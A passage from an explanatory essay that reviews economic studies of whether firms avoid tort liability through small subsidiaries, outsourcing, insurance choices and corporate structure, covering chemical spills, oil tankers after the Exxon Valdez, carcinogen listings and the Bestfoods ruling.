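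Suppose a manufacturer has $500 million in assets and 5,000 workers, fifty of whom handle a substance that causes cancer. If it keeps that work in-house, the fifty workers' future claims put the whole $500 million at risk. If it buys the treated parts from a supplier with $2 million in assets, the supplier's workers can normally reach only the $2 million, and the supplier may have paid that to its owners and closed before they fall ill. The manufacturer can therefore shed most of its exposure to disease claims by outsourcing the work of one percent of its workforce.

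Owners can escape liability by dissolving their company because victims have only a limited time to pursue them afterward. Hansmann and Kraakman put the usual period at three to five years. Delaware allowed three years in 1990, and a model statute for the states allowed five. A victim whose cancer takes twenty years to develop would be too late to sue the owners. Someone who buys the whole business as a going concern may inherit its liabilities, so the owners are safest if they sell the machines one by one. That costs them little if the company is a workshop whose value lies in its equipment, but a lot if customers pay for its name.

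*The Effect of Latent Hazards on Firm Exit in Manufacturing Industries* (1998) examines exit, the step that defeats a late claim. Exits are hard to interpret. A small company in a dangerous industry may close because its owners want to be gone before the lawsuits arrive, because lawsuits have already ruined it, or for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, as small companies often do. Closures would be good evidence of firms avoiding liability only if they came before the claims and were more common where the disease takes longest to appear.

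Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that includes a change in liability rules in the early 1970s. If companies were shedding dangerous work to escape the new liability, small firms should have appeared faster in hazardous industries than elsewhere. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's summary, the rate at which small firms formed did rise noticeably in the more hazardous industries, compared with overall industrial trends. Alberini and Austin add that the entry was especially pronounced in sectors where workers' exposure to toxic substances created a high potential liability for long-term illness.

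Comparing industries helps rule out a general trend toward starting small companies, which would have raised entry in safe industries as well. The comparison is less able to rule out other changes that mainly affected dangerous industries. For instance, Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and regulators often ask less of small employers. Alberini and Austin mention a rule that required larger companies to write formal emergency plans for dangerous chemicals but exempted smaller ones. That rule may date from after 1980, but such exemptions could draw small companies into dangerous work even if nobody was thinking about lawsuits.

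This research covers workers' exposure to disease, not injuries from products or sudden accidents such as explosions. Ringleb and Wiggins observed that small firms had entered and inferred that large firms were divesting, but they did not observe anyone's motive. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the newcomers were subsidiaries of larger firms and how many were independent. The inference fits a subsidiary that takes over one step of its parent's production better than it fits an independent newcomer, which may have entered simply because having little to lose keeps its costs down, as in van 't Veld and colleagues' model of an industry.

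In the summary of the article's later reprint (Ringleb and Wiggins 2002, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*), the conclusion is only that divestiture "may be a significant problem".

### A stronger claim than the evidence

Hansmann and Kraakman described Ringleb and Wiggins's finding much more boldly in the main text of their 1991 article than in their footnote. In the main text, they wrote that a very large proportion of the small firms that had entered all hazardous industries over the past twenty-five years were "motivated primarily by a desire to avoid liability" for harm to consumers, employees and the environment. In the footnote, they wrote that small firms formed faster in hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins had studied only thirteen years, and only the diseases of workers.

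An increase in entry is also weak evidence of why the typical firm entered. Suppose a hazardous industry would normally have gained 100 small firms in a year and instead gained 130. Even if the wish to avoid liability explains the whole increase, it explains the entry of only 30 of the 130 firms, or fewer than one in four.

Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and waste companies had publicly acknowledged using subsidiaries to avoid tort liability. Philip Morris, for example, set up a holding company so that claims against one of its businesses would be less likely to reach the others. This is far better evidence of motive than a count of new firms, and it comes from the maker of a dangerous product. But it concerns a large company's restructuring and doesn't show how many small firms were created to avoid liability.

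The same finding has also led to different advice. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that lawsuits may be a poor way to control hazardous industry, while Hansmann and Kraakman thought one might just as easily blame limited liability.

### Could solvent firms produce the same pattern?

Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, questioned whether entry is evidence that firms are avoiding liability. He modeled a competitive industry in which every firm can pay for all the harm it does, so no owner gains by hiding assets. Higher liability can still bring new firms into the industry in this model.

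In a competitive industry, firms tend toward the size that minimizes their average cost per unit, including expected damages. If higher liability raises the cost of a firm's last unit by more than it raises the average, that size becomes smaller. The price also rises, so customers buy less. But the number of firms still rises if each firm's output falls by a larger percentage than total sales.

Adding numbers to Hamilton's worked example makes the effect clear. Suppose a firm that makes *y* units must pay 100 + *y*² in damages if it has an accident, and each unit costs 0.2/*a* to produce, where *a* is the probability of an accident and both amounts are in thousands of dollars. Safer production therefore costs more per unit. The total cost per unit is lowest when a firm makes 10 units with a 10 percent chance of an accident. Each unit then costs $2,000 to make and carries $2,000 in expected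 damages, so it sells for $4,000. If customers buy 1,000 units at that price, the market has room for 100 firms.

Now suppose the law changes and an accident costs the firm 100 + 16*y*². The cheapest plan is to make only 2.5 units, with a 5 percent chance of an accident, and the price doubles to $8,000. If customers still buy 750 units, the industry needs 300 firms. It then has three times as many firms, each a quarter of the former size, and production is safer, even though no firm is avoiding liability.

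If customers buy only 200 units at the higher price, however, the industry needs just 80 firms, so 20 of the original 100 must leave. Hamilton remarks that in his example firms enter whenever the part of liability that grows with output rises relative to the fixed part. That is too broad because it leaves out the fall in sales, which his general condition includes. Under that condition, entry is more likely when sales respond little to price, when expected damages are small compared with revenue, and when the extra liability is much larger for the last unit than for the average one.

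In Hamilton's model, the entry of many small firms is harmless. Strict liability leads to the right amounts of output and safety, and the new firms are part of how the industry reaches them. Ringleb and Wiggins saw the same pattern of entry as a sign that liability was failing. Counting firms can't show which view is right, because a count doesn't measure the new firms' assets or how many people they injure.

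Hamilton showed that entry alone doesn't prove divestiture, but his mechanism does not obviously explain what happened in the 1970s. The number of workers who fall ill from a toxic substance is probably roughly proportional to the number exposed. If higher liability adds about the same cost to every unit of output, Hamilton's own results imply that firms stay the same size and, because the higher price reduces sales, become fewer. Liability would lead to entry only if it burdened large employers more heavily for some other reason. It would do so if lawyers preferred to sue large companies, but then small firms would have an advantage partly because they are not worth suing, which is close to what Ringleb and Wiggins had in mind.

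### Chemical spills under state law

Accident records can provide some of the information that a count of firms leaves out. Alberini and Austin used them to study American laws on hazardous-waste sites. Since 1980, the federal law, known as Superfund, has held polluters strictly liable for the cost of cleaning up the worst sites. Many states passed their own "mini-Superfund" laws for the remaining sites. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability, and by 1995, 40 did. The others relied on negligence.

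Alberini and Austin's first study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), counted by state and year the spills that companies and others reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1995. The records include 12,662 releases of acids, 5,995 of ammonia, 3,412 of chlorine and more than 2,000 of certain industrial solvents. The analysis covered only spills at fixed sites such as factories. Alberini and Austin controlled for the number of factories in a state and the hazardous waste it generated. They also controlled for population density and membership of environmental groups, which might affect whether people report a spill.

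States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than comparable states with negligence rules. The difference disappeared for the solvents once Alberini and Austin controlled for each state's mix of industries, but it remained for ammonia and chlorine.

They then analyzed the two groups of states separately to see whether spills were associated with small plants or large ones. They had no data on firms' assets, so they used plants with fewer than 20 employees as a proxy for firms with few assets. Such plants made up about two-thirds of all manufacturing plants but shipped only about two percent of the goods by value. The table shows the approximate percentage increase in spills associated with a one percent increase in the number of plants of each size. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

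| Chemical | Strict liability: small plants | Strict liability: large plants | Negligence: small plants | Negligence: large plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acids | 1.08 | −0.29* | −0.80 | 1.09 |
| Chlorine | 1.55 | −0.81 | −0.13* | 0.33* |
| Ammonia | 0.71 | 0.05* | 0.84* | −0.34* |

Acid spills rose with the number of small plants under strict liability and with the number of large plants under negligence. Alberini and Austin concluded that small firms cause a disproportionate share of some spills where liability is strict. This fits Shavell's theory and helps explain why strict-liability states had more spills. Those states also had more plants of both sizes. With the actual numbers of plants, the figures are 15.6 acid spills a year under strict liability and 11.9 under negligence. If both kinds of state had had the same number of plants, the figures would have been similar, at 9.5 and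 10.9.

The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. The records seldom identify the company responsible, so Alberini and Austin could not match spills to plants. They knew only that states with more small plants had more spills, and the large plants in those states could have caused some of them. States with many small plants also tend to have many large ones, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. That may be why some of the estimates are implausible, such as the −0.80 in the table, which would imply that small plants prevent acid spills. For ammonia, the estimates for small plants are much the same under both laws. The test statistic for the difference between the two kinds of state is 3.43, well below the 5.99 needed for significance, although Alberini and Austin wrote that the difference was significant for ammonia too.

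Small plants may also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to their owners' wealth. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* examined 17,481 workplace deaths between 1992 and 2001. Among manufacturers with at least 1,000 workers, the death rate at plants with fewer than 20 workers was nearly eight times the rate at larger plants. These small plants belonged to large companies with plenty to lose, so a lack of assets does not explain their higher death rate. Alberini and Austin partly answered this kind of objection. If small plants were simply worse at safety, they should also cause more than their share of spills under negligence liability, but for acids and chlorine they did not appear to.

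Another result suggests that firms respond to what they stand to lose. Among strict-liability states, those that could charge uncooperative polluters punitive damages had about a fifth fewer acid spills, as did those that made polluters compensate victims. Neither provision made a measurable difference in negligence states.

### States choose their laws

The first spill study has a weakness because states choose their liability laws, and a state with many spills has more reason to choose a strict one. Someone who compares states could therefore mistake an effect of spills for a cause, just as they might conclude that fire engines cause fires because towns with more fires buy more of them. Economists call such a law endogenous, meaning that the problem the law is supposed to affect also helps determine whether a state adopts it.

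Alberini and Austin dealt with this in their second study, which counted the people injured in chemical spills instead of the spills themselves. The average was about 13 people per state per year. At first, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states, which made strict liability look even worse than before. Alberini and Austin then compared each state with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between states, such as an unusually dangerous mix of factories. The gap shrank to about 40 percent. But this method can't remove the effect of a spate of accidents that leads a state to change its law.

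So they modeled the choice of law directly, in two steps. They first estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability in a given year, using its past spills and injuries, its industries, its voters' education and politics, and its budget. States with more past spills and injuries were indeed more likely to have it. In the second step they related injuries to this estimated likelihood instead of to the law itself. The effect of strict liability changed direction. A state with strict liability now had about half as many injuries as a similar state without it, by Alberini and Austin's reckoning. (Their coefficient taken alone implies a reduction of more than 60 percent.)

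The method requires that the variables used to predict a state's law affect this year's injuries only through the law or through other factors the analysis controls for. Past injuries probably fail this requirement, because a state with many factory injuries last year is likely to have many this year, whatever its law. But this failure should make strict liability look more harmful than it is, so it probably doesn't explain why the estimate turned favorable. Alberini and Austin could not compute the standard errors that a two-step estimate requires and used a simpler correction, so their estimate of the effect's size may be less precise than it looks.

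They also found that injuries in strict-liability states fell by about 10 percent in the five years after adoption. This adds little support, because the calculation did not account for nationwide changes from year to year, and safer factories everywhere would have produced the same decline.

The difference between small and large plants remained under the new method. Under strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small plants was associated with a 1.24 percent increase in injuries, while the number of large plants made no measurable difference. Under negligence, a 1 percent increase in the number of large plants was associated with a 1.73 percent increase in injuries. If large firms respond to strict liability more than small firms do, strict liability can reduce total injuries while small firms account for more of those that remain.

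### More small firms, or riskier ones?

Between 1987 and 1995, as more states adopted strict liability, the share of plants with fewer than 20 employees rose only from 67 to 70 percent. Small plants outnumbered large ones by about two to one both in states with strict liability and in those without it. Alberini and Austin noted in 1998 that this counted against the idea that strict liability had led large firms to set up small ones, but a year later they wrote that the shifting of risky work to small firms appeared to be widespread.

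Alberini and Austin became more careful in later versions. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Austin and Alberini (2001) suggested that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown in response to the laws. The journal version, published under the same title (Alberini and Austin, 2002), kept that wording. Specialization doesn't require new firms. For example, an existing metalworking shop can take over the acid baths from a large factory without changing the number of firms.

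Small firms multiplied in the 1970s but not under the state waste laws, for several possible reasons. Superfund had already imposed strict liability across the country, so a state law passed in 1990 added little to companies' existing liability, and those that wanted to restructure may have done so earlier. It was also harder to escape these laws by hiring another firm, because Superfund makes the company that produced the waste liable along with the firm that carried it away. By 1995, 34 of the 40 strict-liability states could also collect the entire cost of a cleanup from any one of the companies responsible, and officials would have reason to choose the richest. Ringleb and Wiggins expected firms to divest mainly because workplace diseases take so long to appear, whereas a spill is usually obvious at once. Or something other than liability may have caused the entry they found.

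There is fairly good evidence that liability affects large and small firms differently, and that small firms can end up with a larger share of the danger. The evidence that large companies cause this by shedding dangerous work is much weaker, because none of these researchers could see who owned a small firm, what it was worth and whom it harmed. Judson Boomhower came closer in a later study, summarized in the American Economic Association's *Risky business*, which compared how large and small Texas oil and gas drillers responded to a 2001 law requiring them to buy insurance. Alberini and Austin's second study is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading, since strict liability seems to have reduced injuries even though some firms could not have paid.

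None of this research measures injuries to customers, and the kind of divestiture Ringleb and Wiggins described is less useful against customers' claims. A manufacturer that buys a part from a small supplier no longer employs the workers who breathe the dust from making it. But it still sells the finished product, and American courts generally hold it liable if a defective part injures a customer. To escape those claims, it would have to stop selling the product or move its sales into a separate company too.

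Product liability might discourage small firms. A study summarized by the US Small Business Administration listed reasons why differences between state product-liability laws might hurt small firms less than large ones. Small firms sell less and so have fewer accidents, have fewer assets to lose, and have invested less in their reputation. But they also pay more for safety and lawyers in proportion to their sales, are less able to bargain with the people who sue them, and depend more on buying insurance. The study predicted that the differing laws would raise small firms' costs and make those costs harder to pass on to customers. If so, a small firm selling a dangerous product may be more likely to leave the market than to profit from having little to lose.

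## Firms that kept risky work in-house or grew larger

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, American lawmakers raised oil shippers' liability so sharply that many people expected large companies to leave the work to small ones. The association of independent tanker owners warned Congress of a shift to single-ship companies with few assets. President Bush expressed a similar concern when he signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act let coastal states set their own liability rules, and by Brooks's count 20 of the 23 states that did so put no limit on what a company might owe.

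If higher liability drives dangerous work into small firms, as Ringleb and Wiggins inferred, it should have done so here.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Some companies did try to avoid liability. Van 't Veld and colleagues collected press reports of these attempts from 1990 and 1991. One oil company had begun placing title to some of its oil at sea with a firm owned by the fugitive trader Marc Rich. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage for at least ten cents a barrel. Big shippers were transferring oil to small "ferry" ships so that their large tankers would not have to enter American waters.

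Van 't Veld and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Ketkar, which found that single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Nine of those eleven years came before the spill, and a steady rise would already have brought the share to about 43 percent in 1989. Figures for only two dates can't show how much of the rise, if any, was a response to the new law.

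For each year from 1982 to 1996, Brooks calculated what share of the crude oil shipped between American ports was carried by roughly the 20 largest oil companies, which he called the majors. He used Army Corps of Engineers records of who operated the vessels. He also looked at how much of the American-flagged tanker fleet the majors owned.

| Year | Crude carried by majors (million tons) | Majors' share of crude carried | Majors' share of fleet |
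|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 109.5 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1991 | 110.3 | 64.4% | 31% |
| 1993 | 99.4 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 85.5 | 66.7% | 42% |

The majors' share of shipments more than doubled in a single year, although it had been predicted to fall. Brooks checked several other explanations. Pipelines carried about as much crude as before, so the oil had not shifted between pipelines and tankers. In Britain, where liability did not change, the majors' tanker shipments rose by 12 percent in 1990 and fell back the next year, while in the United States they rose by 114 percent and stayed high. Worldwide, the majors' share of the tanker fleet was shrinking.

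The size and timing of the jump are still odd. It appears in the full-year figures for 1990, although the act became law only in August, and the majors' share of the fleet did not change until later. Companies may have acted in anticipation of the law, and they can operate ships that they charter from others. Brooks attributed the delay in ownership to the cost of adding and removing ships. But the jump could also come partly from a change in which company the records named as the operator. As a check, Brooks found that the 20 largest operators of 1990 moved 76 percent of the crude that year and only 38 percent the year before. The check is inconclusive because it relies on the same records, and because companies picked for being the largest in one year will usually look smaller in the year before.

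Between 1990 and 1996 the majors' share of the domestic fleet rose from 30 to 42 percent, but the whole fleet shrank by more than a third. The majors' own capacity fell by about 12 percent, while everyone else's fell by nearly half. The majors' share rose because independent owners were leaving the fleet faster than they were, which is different from the majors buying ships to bring the work in-house. About two-thirds of the crude shipped by water between American ports came from Alaska, so the decisions of a few companies on one route could account for much of Brooks's result.

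The companies' own statements are better evidence of motive. ARCO cited the benefits of owner control when it announced that it would carry all its own oil. A senior representative of Chevron's shipping company told Brooks in 1997 that Chevron thought managing its own transport was the best way to minimize liability risk. This fits Brooks's theory that a careless contractor can cost the company that hires it more than the contract saves.

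Ketkar's and Brooks's figures can both be right. Ketkar counted the legal owners of tankers trading in the United States, including tankers that bring in foreign oil. Brooks counted the operators of ships that move oil between American ports, and treated a major oil company's subsidiaries as part of that company. If such a company with ten tankers put each one into its own subsidiary, the number of single-ship companies would rise by ten, but Brooks's figures would not change.

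Many companies did move their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's. Texaco took its name off its fleet of 31 tankers, and Exxon Shipping became Sea-River. Exxon cited the new law as one reason for the name change but denied trying to avoid liability. A 1992 report by the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation, which Brooks quotes, found that companies were still restructuring to limit the assets at risk, but that oil imports were traveling in better ships.

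The independent owners also stayed in the import trade. Jin (1999) noted that unlimited liability made them wary of sending tankers to the United States, and a few stopped. But the United States was the largest market in the world, and 25 of the best-known independents traded there in 1991 much as they had in 1989. Elf Aquitaine and Shell, which had announced that they would cut back, went on chartering ships to American ports. Stricter rules requiring owners to show they could pay for a spill took effect only at the end of 1994, and some owners postponed complying by changing the ship's operator. In December 1994 the Coast Guard received 615 new applications for certificates under the old rules, compared with about 124 in a normal month.

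Spills from tankers and barges fell from 706 in 1990 to 435 in 1996, and the volume spilled was far lower in every year after 1990 than in 1989 or 1990, though a few big accidents account for most of the volume. The feared increase in spills from careless operators with rusty ships did not happen. But the law also required double hulls on new ships, and oil companies began to inspect the vessels they chartered more strictly, so the decline can't show how much of it came from the major oil companies keeping the work in-house.

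How much compensation the victims of a very large accident receive depends heavily on which firm did the work. The explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 killed eleven workers and imposed costs in the tens of billions of dollars. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) argued that BP's unusual wealth made full compensation feasible, and that victims would have recovered only part of their losses from a medium-sized or even a large company.

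### Buying other businesses

A company facing a new liability can also grow, which gives it more money to pay claims and more to lose. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) found that many companies grew after scientists discovered that a chemical their workers already handled might cause cancer.

American workers who fall ill because of their work usually get compensation without having to prove fault, and in return they can't sue their employer for negligence. They can still sue in some cases, for example when the employer knew of a danger and took few precautions. Discovering that a chemical causes cancer therefore raises a company's risk of very large claims but hardly affects its earnings at the time, because the workers may not fall ill for decades. This lets researchers study how companies respond to the risk itself.

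Gormley and Matsa took the dates of discovery from a federal list of carcinogens, to which the government added 121 chemicals after 1981. A government survey of 4,490 workplaces in 1981–83 showed which industries used each one. They counted a company as exposed if at least 7.5 percent of the workers surveyed in its industry handled a newly listed chemical. They compared the 2,209 exposed companies with 8,373 others in the same broad sectors. Before the listings, the two groups were similar in size, debt and growth.

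In the March 2010 manuscript, the exposed companies' assets grew about 10 percent more than the other companies' did, mostly within two or three years of the listing. The extra growth was concentrated in companies with weak finances. Among exposed companies at the highest risk of bankruptcy, assets grew 38 percent more and sales 48 percent more than at similar unexposed companies. Exposed companies at low risk of bankruptcy did not grow faster than their unexposed counterparts.

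At least 47 percent of the extra growth came from buying other companies. Firms in exposed industries made about 6.6 percent more acquisitions, many of them in unrelated lines of business. The companies they bought were on average 39 percent larger than those bought by unexposed firms, and produced more cash for their size.

This growth is the opposite of what a simple version of the judgment-proof theory implies, since owners gain by keeping such a company small. If the $15 million company in the earlier plant example issues shares to buy an unrelated business worth $60 million, it has $75 million at stake. Its cheapest choice becomes high care instead of none, and its expected cost for care and damages rises from $1.5 million to $4.5 million a year. The purchase leaves shareholders $3 million a year worse off, although it makes the neighbors safer.

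Investors disliked these acquisitions. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 1.35 percent relative to what market movements would predict, about 1.3 percentage points worse than for acquisitions by unexposed companies. The exposed companies also paid a premium over the target's market price that was nearly 14 percentage points higher. Overpaying would lower the buyer's share price even without any liability, so some of the fall may reflect the higher premium rather than the assets that victims could now reach.

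Gormley and Matsa conclude in the published article that managers seem to have expanded their companies, at shareholders' expense, mainly because of their own exposure to the company's risk. A shareholder with fifty different stocks can ignore the bankruptcy of one company, but its chief executive may lose a job, a reputation and most of his savings. The conclusion rests partly on differences between companies. Where managers were well protected from being ousted by a takeover, assets grew by almost 35 percent after the listing. Growth was also larger where senior managers owned more of the stock, and where there were few big institutional investors to watch them. Managers who expanded their companies significantly were less likely to lose their positions later.

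Companies whose shareholders had more control did not grow. They paid out more money to their shareholders instead, as van ’t Veld and colleagues' model predicts. This part of the study therefore supports the theory, at least for companies whose managers do what the owners want. (The measure of protection from takeovers was available for only 18 percent of the companies, mostly large ones.)

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, found similar behavior at companies that faced no new liability. When states passed laws that protected managers from takeovers, the affected companies took fewer risks and made over a quarter more diversifying acquisitions than unaffected companies in the same state and industry. Investors disliked those purchases too. This makes it more plausible that managers buy other businesses to protect themselves, whatever danger they face.

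These findings contradict Ringleb and Wiggins less directly than they might seem to. Ringleb and Wiggins studied whether companies shed work that would create future claims. The companies in the carcinogen study had already exposed their workers, and selling the factory would not have freed them from those claims. Gormley and Matsa measured how much companies grew, not whether they kept handling the chemical. A company could have bought a food business and handed the chemical work to a small contractor in the same year. The data also cover mainly publicly traded companies, so the small private firms that might have taken on such work are missing.

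The finding should carry over best to products a company has already sold. A drug maker that learns of a side effect can't undo ten years of sales, so its managers have much the same reason to buy a steady, profitable business. They have less reason before the danger is known.

### Dropping product liability insurance

The price of product liability insurance in the United States rose suddenly in 1985 and 1986. In one survey of large companies, the share paying more than $500,000 a year for cover beyond a standard policy rose from less than 10 percent before the increase to 48 percent in 1986. Premiums rose by much more than expected claims, so the price increase gives some idea of which firms buy insurance when it is poor value.

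Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen (2005), in *Corporate risk management*, found 115 previously insured companies whose annual reports showed whether they kept their cover. Sixty dropped it and 55 kept it. Many of the companies made drugs and other chemicals, machinery or measuring instruments.

Large companies and companies without debt were more likely to drop their insurance. They could pay for a bad accident themselves, so going uninsured did not make them judgment-proof. But among companies with debt, the more heavily indebted ones were also less likely to stay insured. An increase in debt of one standard deviation lowered the chance of keeping insurance by 15 to 21 percentage points. Beatty and colleagues argued that, because of limited liability, the shareholders of a heavily indebted company have little to protect, much as Shavell argued about people with few assets.

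Beatty and colleagues looked at the companies again in 1989. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from day to day, and it rose in both groups. The standard deviation of daily returns went from 2.6 to 3.7 percent among companies that kept their insurance, and from 2.4 to 2.7 percent among those that dropped it. The uninsured companies became less risky only relative to the insured ones. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the uninsured companies had reduced their overall risk to make up for their greater exposure to product claims.

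That difference may not be a response to losing insurance. A company that expected trouble had more reason to stay insured, and its share price would have become more volatile anyway. Beatty and colleagues acknowledge that their reading assumes companies did not anticipate such a change. A steady share price is also weak evidence that a product is safe, and the study had no data on testing, warnings or redesign. Of these studies, it is the closest to product liability, and it shows fairly well that companies weigh their ability to absorb a loss, but not that uninsured companies made safer products.

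### How common is it, and what would a large company lose?

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that secured debt, subsidiaries and similar devices could end the American liability system. The law professor James White disputed this in 1998 with evidence from company balance sheets.

Some of these devices show up on balance sheets. A company that pledges everything it owns to lenders, so that nothing is left for victims, has to report the debt in its accounts. Gormley and Matsa's results on debt are evidence against LoPucki. The exposed companies paid for their growth mainly with new equity, and their debt fell on average as a share of their assets, although they would have had a reason to borrow more if they wanted to put assets beyond victims' reach. But a corporate group usually publishes one set of accounts for the parent and its subsidiaries together.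 Those accounts can look healthy even if the dangerous work is in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, so they don't show how common that arrangement is.

A large company that made itself judgment-proof as a whole would have trouble buying supplies on credit. Suppliers often wait a month or two for their money, but they will not do this for a company that may be unable to pay. Suppose a manufacturer owes its suppliers $300 million at any one time. If they all demanded cash and it had to borrow that sum at 8 percent, it would pay $24 million a year in interest, which is more than it would save by escaping $20 million a year in expected damages. Beatty and colleagues found some evidence that companies care about this, since those with unusually high short-term debts, such as unpaid supplier bills, were more likely to keep their insurance.

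Customers may also leave, particularly if they need repairs, spare parts or a warranty that will still be good in five years. The insurer Lloyd's of London claimed that Exxon spent $2 billion to protect its image after the Valdez spill. Lloyd's had an interest in saying so, because Exxon wanted its insurers to cover part of the spending and they argued that Exxon had no legal duty to spend so much. Still, an oil company with its name on thousands of filling stations has more of a reputation to protect than one with a single ship.

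Much of a big company's value also lies in things that would be lost if it collapsed, such as employees who know how to work together. Gormley and Matsa considered whether this explained why exposed companies grew, since a larger company could pay its claims without breaking up. The explanation is plausible, but they found no difference between companies with a lot of this kind of value and those with little. Beatty and colleagues likewise found no clear link between insurance and the part of a company's market value that isn't recorded on its books.

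Owners who would rather sell a business than risk its collapse may get a lower price because of its potential product liability. In some states, a company that buys a product line can be liable for injuries from units that the previous owner made. Balasubramanian, Sivadasan and Xu (2024), in *Caveat Emptor as an Obstacle to Business Transfers*, found that after states adopted this rule, older manufacturing plants became less likely to be sold, while younger ones, which have had less time to accumulate claims, became more likely to be sold.

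These costs discourage a large company from stripping itself of assets, but they discourage it much less from putting one dangerous activity into a subsidiary. The parent can keep its credit and its customers while the subsidiary holds the risk. Gormley and Matsa doubted that this works well for workplace disease, because courts may make the parent pay, and because the rule that stops workers from suing their employer usually doesn't protect the employer's parent. No such rule protects a company from its customers' claims, so it has no protection to lose by moving a dangerous product into a subsidiary. A subsidiary may therefore be more attractive for a dangerous product than for a dangerous workplace.

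## Court rulings and laboratory games as experiments

Companies choose their own structure and states choose their own laws, so a correlation between accidents and either corporate structure or state law can have many explanations. A court ruling can help separate these explanations because it changes the law for some companies and not for others. Researchers compare how the affected companies changed after the ruling with how similar, unaffected companies changed over the same years. Anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the remaining difference is the effect of the ruling.

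### A ruling that protected parent companies

The Superfund law makes the owner or operator of a polluted site pay for its cleanup, but Congress did not specify when a parent company counts as the operator of its subsidiary's factory. The federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, disagreed. In three circuits, a parent was liable if it had the power to control the polluter. In four others, it was liable if it actually exercised control, for example by taking part in the subsidiary's daily business. In the remaining four, the government could reach the parent only by piercing the corporate veil.

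In June 1998, the Supreme Court settled when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution at a subsidiary's facility, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The food company Bestfoods had set up a subsidiary in 1965 to buy a chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan. Another company took over the plant in 1972 and went bankrupt, and state inspectors found thousands of leaking drums and soil saturated with chemicals. The justices ruled unanimously that a parent must pay only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies do not count as operating the facility.

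Parents therefore gained protection in seven circuits, while the law stayed much the same in the other four. In the earlier example of ten plants in ten companies, the owners ordered better care when a court was likely to let victims collect from the sister companies. *Bestfoods* made that kind of outcome less likely, so Shavell's theory predicts less care. But the ruling could also have been expected to increase care. Where courts had asked whether the parent exercised control, a parent could limit its liability by staying out of its subsidiary's affairs, just as Brooks's oil companies had a reason not to supervise their contractors. After the ruling, a parent could set safety policy without risking liability for doing so.

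Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The sample in the final manuscript (Akey and Appel 2020) covers 1994 to 2003 and includes 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants. Each plant reported about four chemicals to the EPA, and about half the plants were in the seven circuits. Akey and Appel compare each affected plant with plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemical, so a parent's financial trouble or a cheap new substitute for a solvent would affect both sides of the comparison.

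The figure covers the five years after the ruling and counts only waste that goes into the ground, for example in landfills and underground wells, because Superfund cleanups mostly concern soil and groundwater. More than four in five of the records show no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel worked with logarithms and expressed the change as a share of the average logarithm. The figure therefore does not mean that the plants released 5 to 9 percent more pounds of waste, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size in pounds.

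Plants polluted more because they took less care. They reported 15 to 17 percent fewer improvements to the production process, such as better equipment. Cheaper measures such as better record keeping did not change. Neither output nor employment changed detectably, although in theory a firm that escapes part of its liability should also do more of the dangerous activity. Akey and Appel's explanation is that much of the cost of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution is for equipment and does not vary with small changes in output.

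### Which subsidiaries polluted more

A parent gains nothing from the ruling if its subsidiary can pay for its own cleanups. If the theory is right, the extra pollution should come from subsidiaries that could not pay for theirs, and it did. The table shows the change for several groups of plants. Changes in emissions are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes, and changes in process improvements are in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates not significant at the 5 percent level. The rows about parents cover only publicly traded parents.

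| Plants | Ground emissions | Records with a process improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary with a weaker credit score | +8.6 | −1.7 |
| Subsidiary with a stronger credit score | −5.0* | +0.8* |
| Parent already cleaning up a site | +24.9 | −1.8 |
| Parent not cleaning up a site | +5.7* | 0.0* |
| Parent closer to financial distress | +37.8 | −3.0 |
| Parent further from financial distress | +12.5 | −0.9* |

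These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because, within each group, plants in the seven circuits already differed in several ways from plants in the other four, and Akey and Appel advise interpreting them with caution.

Emissions rose mainly at companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. The managers Gormley and Matsa studied bought other businesses to protect themselves from risk, and executives who are paid to take risks may want that protection less.

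After the ruling, the share of affected subsidiaries with a credit score that signals a high risk of paying late also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Parents may have put less money into their subsidiaries, or the dirtier plants may have faced higher cleanup costs. Closures were too rare for Akey and Appel to tell whether they increased.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. In the days after the Supreme Court heard the case in March 1998, the shares of parent companies with many affected plants rose roughly one percent more than those of other parents. They did not outperform the others when the decision came in June, perhaps because investors had already guessed the outcome from the justices' questions.

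### How far to trust the result

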